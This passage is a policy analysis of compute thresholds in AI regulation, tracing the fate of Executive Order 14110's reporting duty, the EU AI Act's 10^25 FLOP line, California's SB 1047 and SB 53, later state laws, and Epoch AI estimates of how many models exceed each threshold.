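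Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), followed three days later and already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". But its accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (White House, 2025), attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, as does a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). Trump's formal White House letter to Congress in March 2025 is better evidence, and it attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14148.

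Neither January order mentions training compute, the Defense Production Act or the reporting duty. The second describes its targets only as policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation". The White House fact sheet is slightly more specific, criticizing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI". That phrase probably covers the reporting duty, because the duty was the Biden order's most direct demand on private companies. The 2024 Republican platform had promised repeal on similarly general grounds, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI.

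In the December 2025 order, Trump called Biden's policy an attempt to "paralyze this industry". That description doesn't fit the reporting duty well, since the Commerce Department expected it to affect at most 15 companies, but Biden's order also covered much else.

### The unfinished rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security had not finalized its quarterly reporting rule, so the rule was not binding. The revocation removed the president's instruction to write it. Executive Order 14179 also required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any action under the old order that hindered American "AI dominance". If an agency could not do so immediately, it had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

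The Bureau of Industry and Security does not appear to have published a formal withdrawal of its proposed reporting rule. An online tracker of Federal Register notices still listed the rule as "proposed" in early 2026, but the listing has no practical effect. Revoking the executive order did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order similar reports as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. Such an order would be open to the same legal objections.

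The change of president explains the end of the reporting duty better than a legal defeat does, because the new administration scrapped the requirements and nobody appears to have sued over them. The Institute for Law & AI had concluded from the public comments that a court challenge was unlikely, and it expected the requirements to stay unless the next administration removed them.

An export rule that Biden's Commerce Department issued in January 2025 also used the 10^26 threshold. It would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more compute than that. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May, before companies had to comply.

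### Was the Defense Production Act the right law?

The first objection was legal. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told reporters in December 2023 that some in his party were worried about Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. The next month, Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) quoted Rounds as saying "There's not a national emergency" on AI.

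Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on technology, made the argument most fully in March 2024. According to the House hearing record, she asked what test results had to do with defence production and called the use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal". She argued that the country was not at war and that if AI was an emergency, it was a permanent one, so the president's new powers would have no natural end. The month before, the attorneys general of 20 states had argued in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that the reporting duty had no legal authority.

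The lack of a war or emergency is a weak objection to a request for information, because the bureau already used the same power for routine surveys of defence suppliers. It is harder to say whether the subject matter fitted the Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, compared the order with the Act's text and history and found that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible crises of supply and production. Biden had stretched it before, to relieve a shortage of baby formula and promote renewable energy, as The Washington Times (2024) noted. Baby formula has little to do with munitions, but unlike the results of a chatbot's safety test, it is a physical product that was in short supply.

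One defender of the order told Axios that the reporting was "really just an information gathering exercise" and not an approval process. That answers the charge that Biden had set up a licensing system, but mandatory reporting also needs authorisation from Congress.

In June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, pressed Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on this point, and she cited other uses of the Defense Production Act, such as semiconductors. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) treats her answer as an evasion. The foundation, which opposed the rule, is too harsh, because semiconductors are also a largely civilian technology with military uses. The example supports surveying who is building large models and clusters, but gives less support to demanding test results on biological weapons.

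Huddleston (2024), a witness at the March hearing, called the use of the Act the order's most notable overreach and warned that it is hard to take back a power once the executive has claimed it. The next president, however, stopped using this power on his first day in office.

### Trade secrets and the burden on companies

Mace also asked whether Commerce could keep companies' secrets safe, given that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. Mace described a duty to hand over the "crown jewel secrets" of powerful AI systems "on a daily basis", and the witness Adam Thierer agreed that Commerce could not be trusted with them. The exchange appears in the R Street Institute's *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO*.

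Mace exaggerated the duty. The bureau proposed quarterly reports, not daily ones, and companies did not have to hand over their models' weights. But a description of a company's defences and a list of its model's weaknesses would be valuable to a spy.

Trade associations raised the same worry in more practical terms in their comments on the proposed rule. The SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, objected to the plan to collect reports by email. Encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a second email does not help if an intruder can read the inbox. The SIIA suggested a secure portal and an isolated system for storing the data. In its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), CCIA asked the bureau to collect less data and to state explicitly that the public could not obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests.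 The Defense Production Act's ban on disclosure already largely met that last request, but it would not prevent theft. Better security would have dealt with most of these complaints without changing who had to report.

The bureau's estimate of the workload, about 330 hours a year for each company, also drew criticism. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and found the figure too low, because each report would need input from the teams responsible for computing, testing, sales forecasts and legal advice. The Chamber wanted annual reports, while the CCIA and the SIIA would have accepted two a year.

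Even if the true figure were ten times higher, each company's reports would have taken less than the work of two full-time employees a year. The computing for a single run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million at Heim and Koessler's price, so a company could hardly have decided against training a large model because of the paperwork.

In the House Oversight Committee's *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO*, another hearing witness, Neil Chilson, suggested that companies might keep their models below the threshold to avoid giving the government sensitive data. It is harder to put a dollar value on this risk than on staff time. But a company that stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations would give up capability that its competitors could sell, so it would do this only if keeping the data secret were worth a great deal to it.

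The three trade associations all asked for a lighter or clearer duty, and none asked the bureau to abandon the compute threshold. The CCIA and the SIIA wanted everyone to count compute in the same way, and recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Omaar (2024) criticised the threshold itself in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, arguing that it could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. The risk of missing models is a reason to add a second trigger, such as a capability test, rather than drop reporting. The burden would affect few open-source projects, given the cost of 10^26 operations.

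Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked the bureau to withdraw the rule. Some supporters of reporting wanted it to go further. *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposed fuller quarterly reports, a registry of large collections of chips and a confidential channel for AI company employees. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also recommended a way for employees and outside experts to report voluntarily. The administration could have used the comments to revise the rule if it had wanted to.

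### Executive Order 14409

The White House returned to the subject in 2026 because of concern about models' hacking abilities. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with the department.

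Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other technology leaders. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Trump as saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with a new model, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), while the order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

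Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute figure. It directs several agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set this up.

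A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that standard. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The developer can decline at every step. The order also bars interpreting this section as authorizing compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits.

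Neither Biden's order nor Trump's required a licence, so the main legal difference is that reporting was compulsory under Biden's order and is voluntary under Trump's.

The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers refuse to take part, the NSA defines covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also warns that gathering detailed information about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. Mace had made much the same objection to the Biden order.

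Companies may feel less free to refuse than the order's text suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and advises Congress to consider how such measures affect companies' compliance. EY reports that some of the order's opponents fear companies that decline to take part could face greater risks, because national security agencies decide which models are covered.

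### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop the models from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should check them again, and an independent committee of the board should receive the results.

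Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation. It creates no legal duty, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. It has no compute threshold because it applies to the companies that signed, which do not include Amazon or Microsoft.

The signatories added deadlines on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

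### What the government learns now

The table compares the information the government would have received under the Biden order, had the 2024 proposal taken effect, with what the two newer arrangements provide.

| | Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal | Executive Order 14409 | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations; owners of large clusters | Developers of models above the NSA's cyber threshold | Six signatories |
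| Compulsory? | Yes | No | No |
| Planned training runs | Reported up to six months ahead | Known only if a developer asks about a model | No provision for telling the government |
| Large computing clusters | Location and computing power | Not covered | Not covered |
| Protection of model weights | Described by the company | No reporting provision | No reporting provision |
| Safety tests | Company sends its own results | Government may test the model itself | Auditors report to the company's board |

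When a developer offers a model for testing, the government may now learn more about it than it would have under the Biden order. Commerce would have received the company's account of its own tests, while Executive Order 14409 lets government experts test the model themselves. This matters most for hacking, where an agency such as the NSA has expertise that few companies can match.

The federal government is no longer guaranteed early notice of large training runs. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations today has no federal duty to report it, even if the company has refused every voluntary agreement. Officials can ask the companies they know about, but they have no compulsory reports identifying others that are building models or clusters of that size.

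The new order also covers fewer kinds of risk. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The agreements with Commerce's testing centre partly fill this gap because they cover misuse and wider national security risks. However, they too depend on a company's consent.

Neither the Biden order nor the two newer arrangements expressly require a company to tell the federal government about an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face.

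## Why did the thresholds survive in Europe and California?

The European and Californian thresholds are still in force mainly because no single official can repeal the EU AI Act or SB 53, whereas President Trump ended the federal reporting duty with a signature. This does not explain how the thresholds became law. In California, the threshold itself does not explain why Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, because he had vetoed a bill with the same threshold of 10^26 operations in 2024. He most likely signed SB 53 because its duties were lighter, although other things also changed that year.

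### How 10^25 entered the AI Act

The EU was already negotiating the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and lawmakers had to quickly add rules for models like the one behind it. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for the developers of all foundation models. National governments were reluctant from the start, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

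In a joint paper in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the law regulate the uses of AI instead of the models themselves. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, and at first they would face no penalties for breaking the codes. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, so with one more government joining them they could have blocked the Act in the Council, where the member states vote.

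The agreement of December 2023 gave both sides part of what they wanted. Parliament got binding duties for every general-purpose model, but most developers had to do little more than document their models and respect copyright, because the expensive duties applied only above 10^25 FLOP. The Code of Practice also resembles what the three governments had asked for, since companies can choose whether to sign it, but the duties behind it are binding whether or not they sign.

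President Biden's order came out about six weeks before the EU agreement, and CSIS reports that its threshold became a benchmark for the European negotiators. They chose a threshold ten times lower, apparently to put it just below the best existing models, whereas the White House's was just above them. After the deal, the Commission said that 10^25 covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, then the most advanced models. GPT-4's rumoured training compute is about twice that threshold.

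The choice probably made the compromise easier to accept. Both models the Commission named were American, so in December 2023 the heavier duties did not appear to affect any European developer.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, as part of a wider effort to make EU regulation cheaper. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. The proposal's best-known aim was to delay the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The Commission argued that technical standards were missing and that member states had been slow to appoint the authorities and certification bodies those rules depend on.

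The Parliament adopted an amended version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July. It postponed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

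The Omnibus did not change Article 51, which contains the 10^25 threshold. The Commission's own page for the article, the best confirmation, shows the law as of 27 July 2026, the day the amendments took effect, and still has the original number. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent reference page, lists eleven changes to the Act, none of them to Article 51. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, adds that the new law neither suspends nor defers the duties for general-purpose models.

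The technology industry had asked for a change. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Commission had missed an opportunity to raise the "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). CCIA had also commented on the proposed American reporting rule. The European consumer organisation BEUC, by contrast, objected that the whole proposal was deregulation to benefit large technology companies.

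The lawmakers could have granted CCIA's request, since the negotiators were evidently willing to add new subjects. The final law adds bans on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material. Neither ban appears in the Commission's summary of its aims.

Even so, the outcome is only weak evidence that they thought 10^25 was still the right number. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law, so nobody had to use the Omnibus to change it. The reasons for the delay also did not apply to general-purpose models, because the duties for these models had already begun in August 2025, with guidelines and a Code of Practice in place. The Commission had also stated that its amendments would not affect which systems the Act regulates.

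### SB 1047: the same number with heavier duties

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill (text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

Because of the cost condition, the bill covered fewer models than its compute threshold alone would have. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million. That amount would have risen as computing became cheaper. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every 2.1 years, $100 million would have paid for nearly 3 × 10^26 operations by late 2026. The bill also adjusted the $100 million for inflation. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute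 threshold, but only the Legislature could have removed the cost condition.

In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the bill's requirements as "not onerous". One reason it gave was that they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which were "not yet known to exist".

The duties were much stricter than anything in Executive Order 14110 or SB 53. Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against sophisticated attackers, write a detailed safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or enable mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, it had to hire an independent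 auditor every year and send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. Companies that rented out large computing clusters also had to check, among other things, whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

Penalties depended on the cost of training. If a violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, a developer that had spent $100 million on computing for training could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

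### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting.

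Both arguments criticise size as a guide to risk, yet Newsom signed SB 53 a year later with the same compute threshold. A small but dangerous model falls outside SB 53, just as it would have fallen outside SB 1047. The new law does much more to address the complaint about strict standards, because a company that uses a large model for something harmless now mainly has to publish information. Newsom may therefore have considered a compute threshold good enough for deciding who must disclose information, but not for deciding who needs a shutdown mechanism and an annual audit.

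Newsom's veto message is not conclusive evidence of his motives, since governors choose which reasons to publish, but it shows that he did not oppose regulation by California. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and asked for a framework based on evidence about where AI was heading. He then commissioned a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gave SB 53 a foundation that SB 1047 had lacked.

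By Newsom's own test, changes in federal policy also gave California a better case for acting alone. He had pointed to the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing, and had written that a California-only approach might be justified "especially absent federal action by Congress". By the time SB 53 reached his desk, Trump had revoked Biden's order, his administration had dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name, and Congress had still passed no law on frontier models.

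### How SB 53 changed in 2025

SB 53 began as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. On 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that it would also require the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. Wiener said these requirements would turn companies' existing voluntary commitments into law.

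The bill then changed twice in two months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the July bill and the amendments that Wiener accepted for a hearing on 16 July. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), was for a hearing on 11 September and covers the 5 September version.

| | Bill of 8 July | Amendments of 16 July | Version of 5 September |
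|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any developer above 10^26 operations | Developers above 10^26 with revenue over $100 million | Any developer above 10^26, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Models covered | The developer's foundation models of any size | Same | Only models above 10^26 |
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Who could change the coverage | Attorney General, from 2027 | Same | Only the Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

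The revenue threshold and the audits were both added to the bill in July. The threshold protected start-ups, and the committee noted that Anthropic had recently suggested $100 million in its own transparency proposal. The audits were a response to the expert group's call for outside checks, and the committee compared a developer without an auditor to a student grading their own exam. By September, the revenue threshold was five times higher and the audits had been removed. The committee presented both changes as a response to opponents' concerns.

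The July version of SB 53 applied the compute threshold only to companies, so a company above it would have had to publish reports on its smaller models too. The September version excluded those smaller models by applying the threshold to models as well. A developer with one model trained using 2 × 10^26 operations and another using 5 × 10^25 now has to publish a transparency report only on the larger one, even if the smaller one is better at something dangerous.

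The July version of California's bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, so the state could have replaced the 10^26 threshold without passing another law. This power, which was later removed, was narrower than the EU's power to designate models. The Attorney General could not extend the definition to companies that had few resources or were far behind the frontier, and could only send the Legislature a proposal to cover them.

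Other amendments also favoured developers. They reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let companies send assessments of risks from internal use to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

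Some of the changes made the bill stricter. The September version lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of a catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50. The July amendments would have completely exempted a start-up with $50 million in revenue, but the September version gave it the lighter duties.

### What the companies wanted

Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. It wrote that the law would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. A company with a published safety policy gains from such a law because its rivals have to bear the same costs.

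Most of the industry's associations opposed the bill, at least as it stood. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless the Legislature amended it further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes, so its list may overstate the opposition to the final text.

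The joint letter from the Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet objected to the revenue test but not to the 10^26 threshold. It argued that small companies can build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. This criticism is reasonable, and the expert group had made it too. It is also convenient for associations with many large members, because the revenue test gives their smaller competitors lighter duties. The letter also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and for a clear statement that a developer is not responsible for versions of its model that others have substantially modified.

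OpenAI also fought SB 53, but by 2026 it wanted California to make the law tougher, according to The Next Web. So the industry had not fully accepted the law when Newsom signed it, and acceptance grew afterwards.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. An earlier version resembled SB 1047, with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. It also covered cheaper models made by distillation, probably because of DeepSeek. CSIS reports that fierce industry opposition led to the removal of a requirement for outside evaluation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, and its final text uses SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

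Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which has a similar structure but requires outside evaluation. CSIS describes Executive Order 14110's compute figure as the reference point for most of these state bills, so the figure is influencing state law even though Trump removed it from federal policy. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for AI, which suggests that support for this kind of law extends well beyond AI safety groups.

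### Testing the explanations

Four factors could explain why the outcomes differed: the legal form of the rule, a change of government, the burden of the duties, and how far the industry accepted them. The table compares seven cases.

| Case | Legal form | New government? | Duties | Industry's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Presidential order | Yes | Light: confidential reports | Trade groups wanted changes to the reports but accepted the threshold | Revoked in January 2025 |
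| Commerce's proposed rule | Draft regulation under the order | Yes | Light: quarterly reports | Same | Never final |
| SB 1047 | Bill passed by the Legislature | No | Heavy: shutdown, audits, limits on release | Trade associations opposed | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | State law | No | Moderate: published frameworks and incident reports | Anthropic in favour; most associations against or wanting changes | In force |
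| EU AI Act | EU law | Partly | Heavy: testing, risk reduction, security | Most leading developers signed the Code; Meta refused; CCIA wanted a higher threshold | In force |
| New York | State law | No | Moderate, close to SB 53 | Opposition removed outside evaluation | Enacted in 2025 |
| Illinois | State law | No | Moderate, plus outside evaluation | Opposition had removed the same requirement elsewhere | Enacted in 2026 |

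The table combines two kinds of success, becoming law and staying in force. SB 1047 never became law, while Executive Order 14110 took effect but was later revoked, so the two may have failed for different reasons.

SB 1047 and SB 53 provide the clearest comparison of how a rule becomes law. They had the same compute threshold and the same author, and both needed the same governor's signature, so none of these factors can explain why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed. SB 53 also includes some newly trained models that SB 1047's cost condition excluded, so the number of models covered can't explain the outcome either. The bills differed in the duties they imposed and in how the industry responded. Comparing them cannot show which difference mattered more, because the duties affected the response. Anthropic, for example, supported SB 53 partly because it dropped SB 1047's mandates.

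Executive Order 14110 shows that light duties do not protect a rule once it is in force. Its duties were lighter than those of SB 53, yet Trump revoked it the day he took office. The order had lasted fifteen months with the same legal form and the same complaints from industry, so it is hard to dispute that the change of government was the immediate cause.

Trump could end the federal duty within hours of taking office only because it rested on an executive order. California's duty is set by state law, so he needs Congress or a court to end it. His administration dislikes state AI laws as well. According to Wiener's announcement, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and proposed to withhold some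 federal money from states with "onerous" ones. SB 53 is still in force a year later.

The AI Act has gone through a milder change of government. European elections in June 2024 produced a new Parliament, and a new Commission took office that December, though under the same president, Ursula von der Leyen. Both then amended the Act and left the threshold as it was. A majority in Parliament and most member states would have to agree to remove it altogether. The threshold's survival supports the explanation based on legal form, although nobody with power over the law seems to have tried to remove the threshold.

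The AI Act became law despite its heavy duties, so such duties do not always prevent a rule from passing. But the comparison with SB 1047 is imperfect. The Act contains no duty to build a shutdown mechanism, and its rules for models place no duties on cloud companies. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome. Reluctant European governments could also bargain the duties down before the final vote, whereas Newsom could only sign or veto the bill in front of him. In California, the bargaining came afterwards and resulted in SB 53.

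Illinois is a further reason for caution about attributing the thresholds' survival to the burden of the duties. What counts as too heavy a duty may change over time. Opposition led California and New York to drop outside audits or evaluation from their laws, but Illinois passed such a requirement within a year. By then, concern about AI had grown in the United States, especially after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model could find software flaws.

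Industry acceptance explains the outcomes least well. CCIA, for example, would have accepted the federal reporting rule if reports were due twice a year, but it opposed SB 53 unless it was amended and called the EU threshold outdated. Only the federal rule disappeared. Companies influenced what the laws contained more than whether they survived, as the amendments to SB 53 and the RAISE Act show.

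### How much seven cases can show

Seven cases are too few to separate four explanations statistically, and these seven are not independent. Commerce's proposed rule depended on Executive Order 14110, so the order's revocation determined the outcome for both. SB 53 was a response to the veto of SB 1047. New York took its final thresholds from SB 53, so its law is weak evidence that California's formula works elsewhere. The European negotiators already had the American order to refer to.

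Some people also worked on more than one of the rules. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the European Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair of another group on the Code and a co-author of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied or advised almost everywhere. CSIS concludes that the rules developed together and did not spread from one place to the others. The thresholds may therefore have survived in both Europe and California because the same people were involved, rather than because of a general principle about which laws last.

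The documents behind each decision are better evidence than the pattern in the table. Trump's order shows who ended the federal duty and under what power. The Assembly committee lists what Wiener gave up in 2025 and says he did so to answer the opposition. The claim that lighter duties led Newsom to sign rests more on inference, because the expert report and the loss of the federal rule came in the same twelve months and may also have influenced him.

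SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, all under Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed it. He leaves office in January 2027, but a successor who disliked the law would still need the Legislature to repeal it.

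## How many models have passed the two lines?

In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, two of which it put above 10^26. These are still the best public figures. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which runs to 3 December 2026, contains no newer total for either threshold, and Epoch AI does not appear to have published one elsewhere. So nobody outside the companies can say exactly how many models the European and Californian rules cover today. But a disclosure from Anthropic in December 2026 shows that California's threshold misses some of the most capable models.

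### The count at each date

OpenAI released GPT-4, the first model above the European threshold of 10^25, in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a forecasting paper that uses Epoch's data, counts four models above the threshold at the end of 2023 and 24 a year later. At that pace, about 13 models had passed it when Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act in June 2024, roughly three times as many as when negotiators reached their deal six months earlier.

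| Date | Event | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | 1 to 4 | 0 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the AI Act | 4 | 0 |
| June 2024 | Parliament and Council adopt the Act | About 13 | 0 |
| December 2024 | Last full month of the executive order | 24 | 0 |
| April 2025 | | About 30 | 2 |
| Mid-2025 | EU duties about to begin | 33 | 2, one of them speculative |
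| December 2026 | EU and Californian thresholds in force | No public total | No public total |

Epoch AI had already found more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) has the count rising from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks, but a running total cannot fall, so 12 was not the total in the spring of 2026. The same page has frontier training compute growing about 44 times a year. This is probably a decimal point error, since Epoch AI gives 4.4 times a year for notable models.

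### How Epoch AI arrives at its figures

Epoch counts only models that their developers have made public. It reviewed the recent releases of seven companies with enough hardware for very large training runs, then searched test leaderboards and Hugging Face's most-downloaded language models for others. It does not count fine-tuned versions of a model separately.

Epoch AI labels nine of its 33 entries "high-precision". For most of these, the developer published the model's size and the amount of training data, so the usual formula gives the compute. Another 14 are "low-precision", and many of those estimates come from test scores. For each test, Epoch fits a curve relating scores to training compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses the curve to estimate a model's compute from its score, repeats this for every test the model has taken, and takes the median.

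Epoch checked this method by leaving out models whose compute was known and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have made it a systemic-risk model in the EU.

The remaining ten entries are "speculative", and eight of them have no figure. Epoch includes OpenAI's o3, for example, because o3 was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and OpenAI had the hardware for a run of that size. Epoch also lists 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but cannot rule out. The total would be 23 if every speculative entry were wrong, and 55 if all 22 borderline models belonged on the list.

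The number of models that trigger duties under the AI Act also differs from the number on Epoch's list. Inflection-2 took 1.0 × 10^25 operations to train, according to its developer, and the Act's threshold covers only models above that figure. Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth when Epoch listed it. Some Chinese models on the list may never have reached the EU market. The Commission treats everything a provider makes from one large pre-training run as a single model, so it might combine some of the OpenAI models that Epoch lists separately.

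### The first models above 10^26

Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 operations. Epoch estimates that its training used 4.6 × 10^26 operations, based on xAI's public statements, the training time and the available hardware. Even a third of that figure would be above the threshold.

xAI's run appears to have met the threshold in Executive Order 14110 while the order was in force, which would mean that at least one company had a run to report. Trump revoked the order four weeks or less before the release. The cluster of 100,000 chips used as an example earlier would need about 133 days for 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and a cluster twice as large would need 67. On either assumption, xAI began training well before the revocation and had very probably passed 10^26 operations by then. What xAI told the Commerce Department about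 the run is not public.

The other model that Epoch estimated to be above 10^26 in mid-2025 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. That estimate is speculative, with a likely range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so Opus 4 may have been below the threshold.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 may have been above the 10^26 line. Epoch AI's list puts it at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, but Epoch's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), written a few months later, supposes a training cost of around $200 million. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, that would buy nearly 3 × 10^26 operations. Estimates for one model can therefore differ by more than a factor of four, even when they use figures from the same institute.

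In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its main findings still listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI also reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a successor to GPT-4 would have needed over 8 × 10^27 operations by December 2026. Either the largest runs have fallen behind the trend or companies no longer publish enough for anyone to estimate them.

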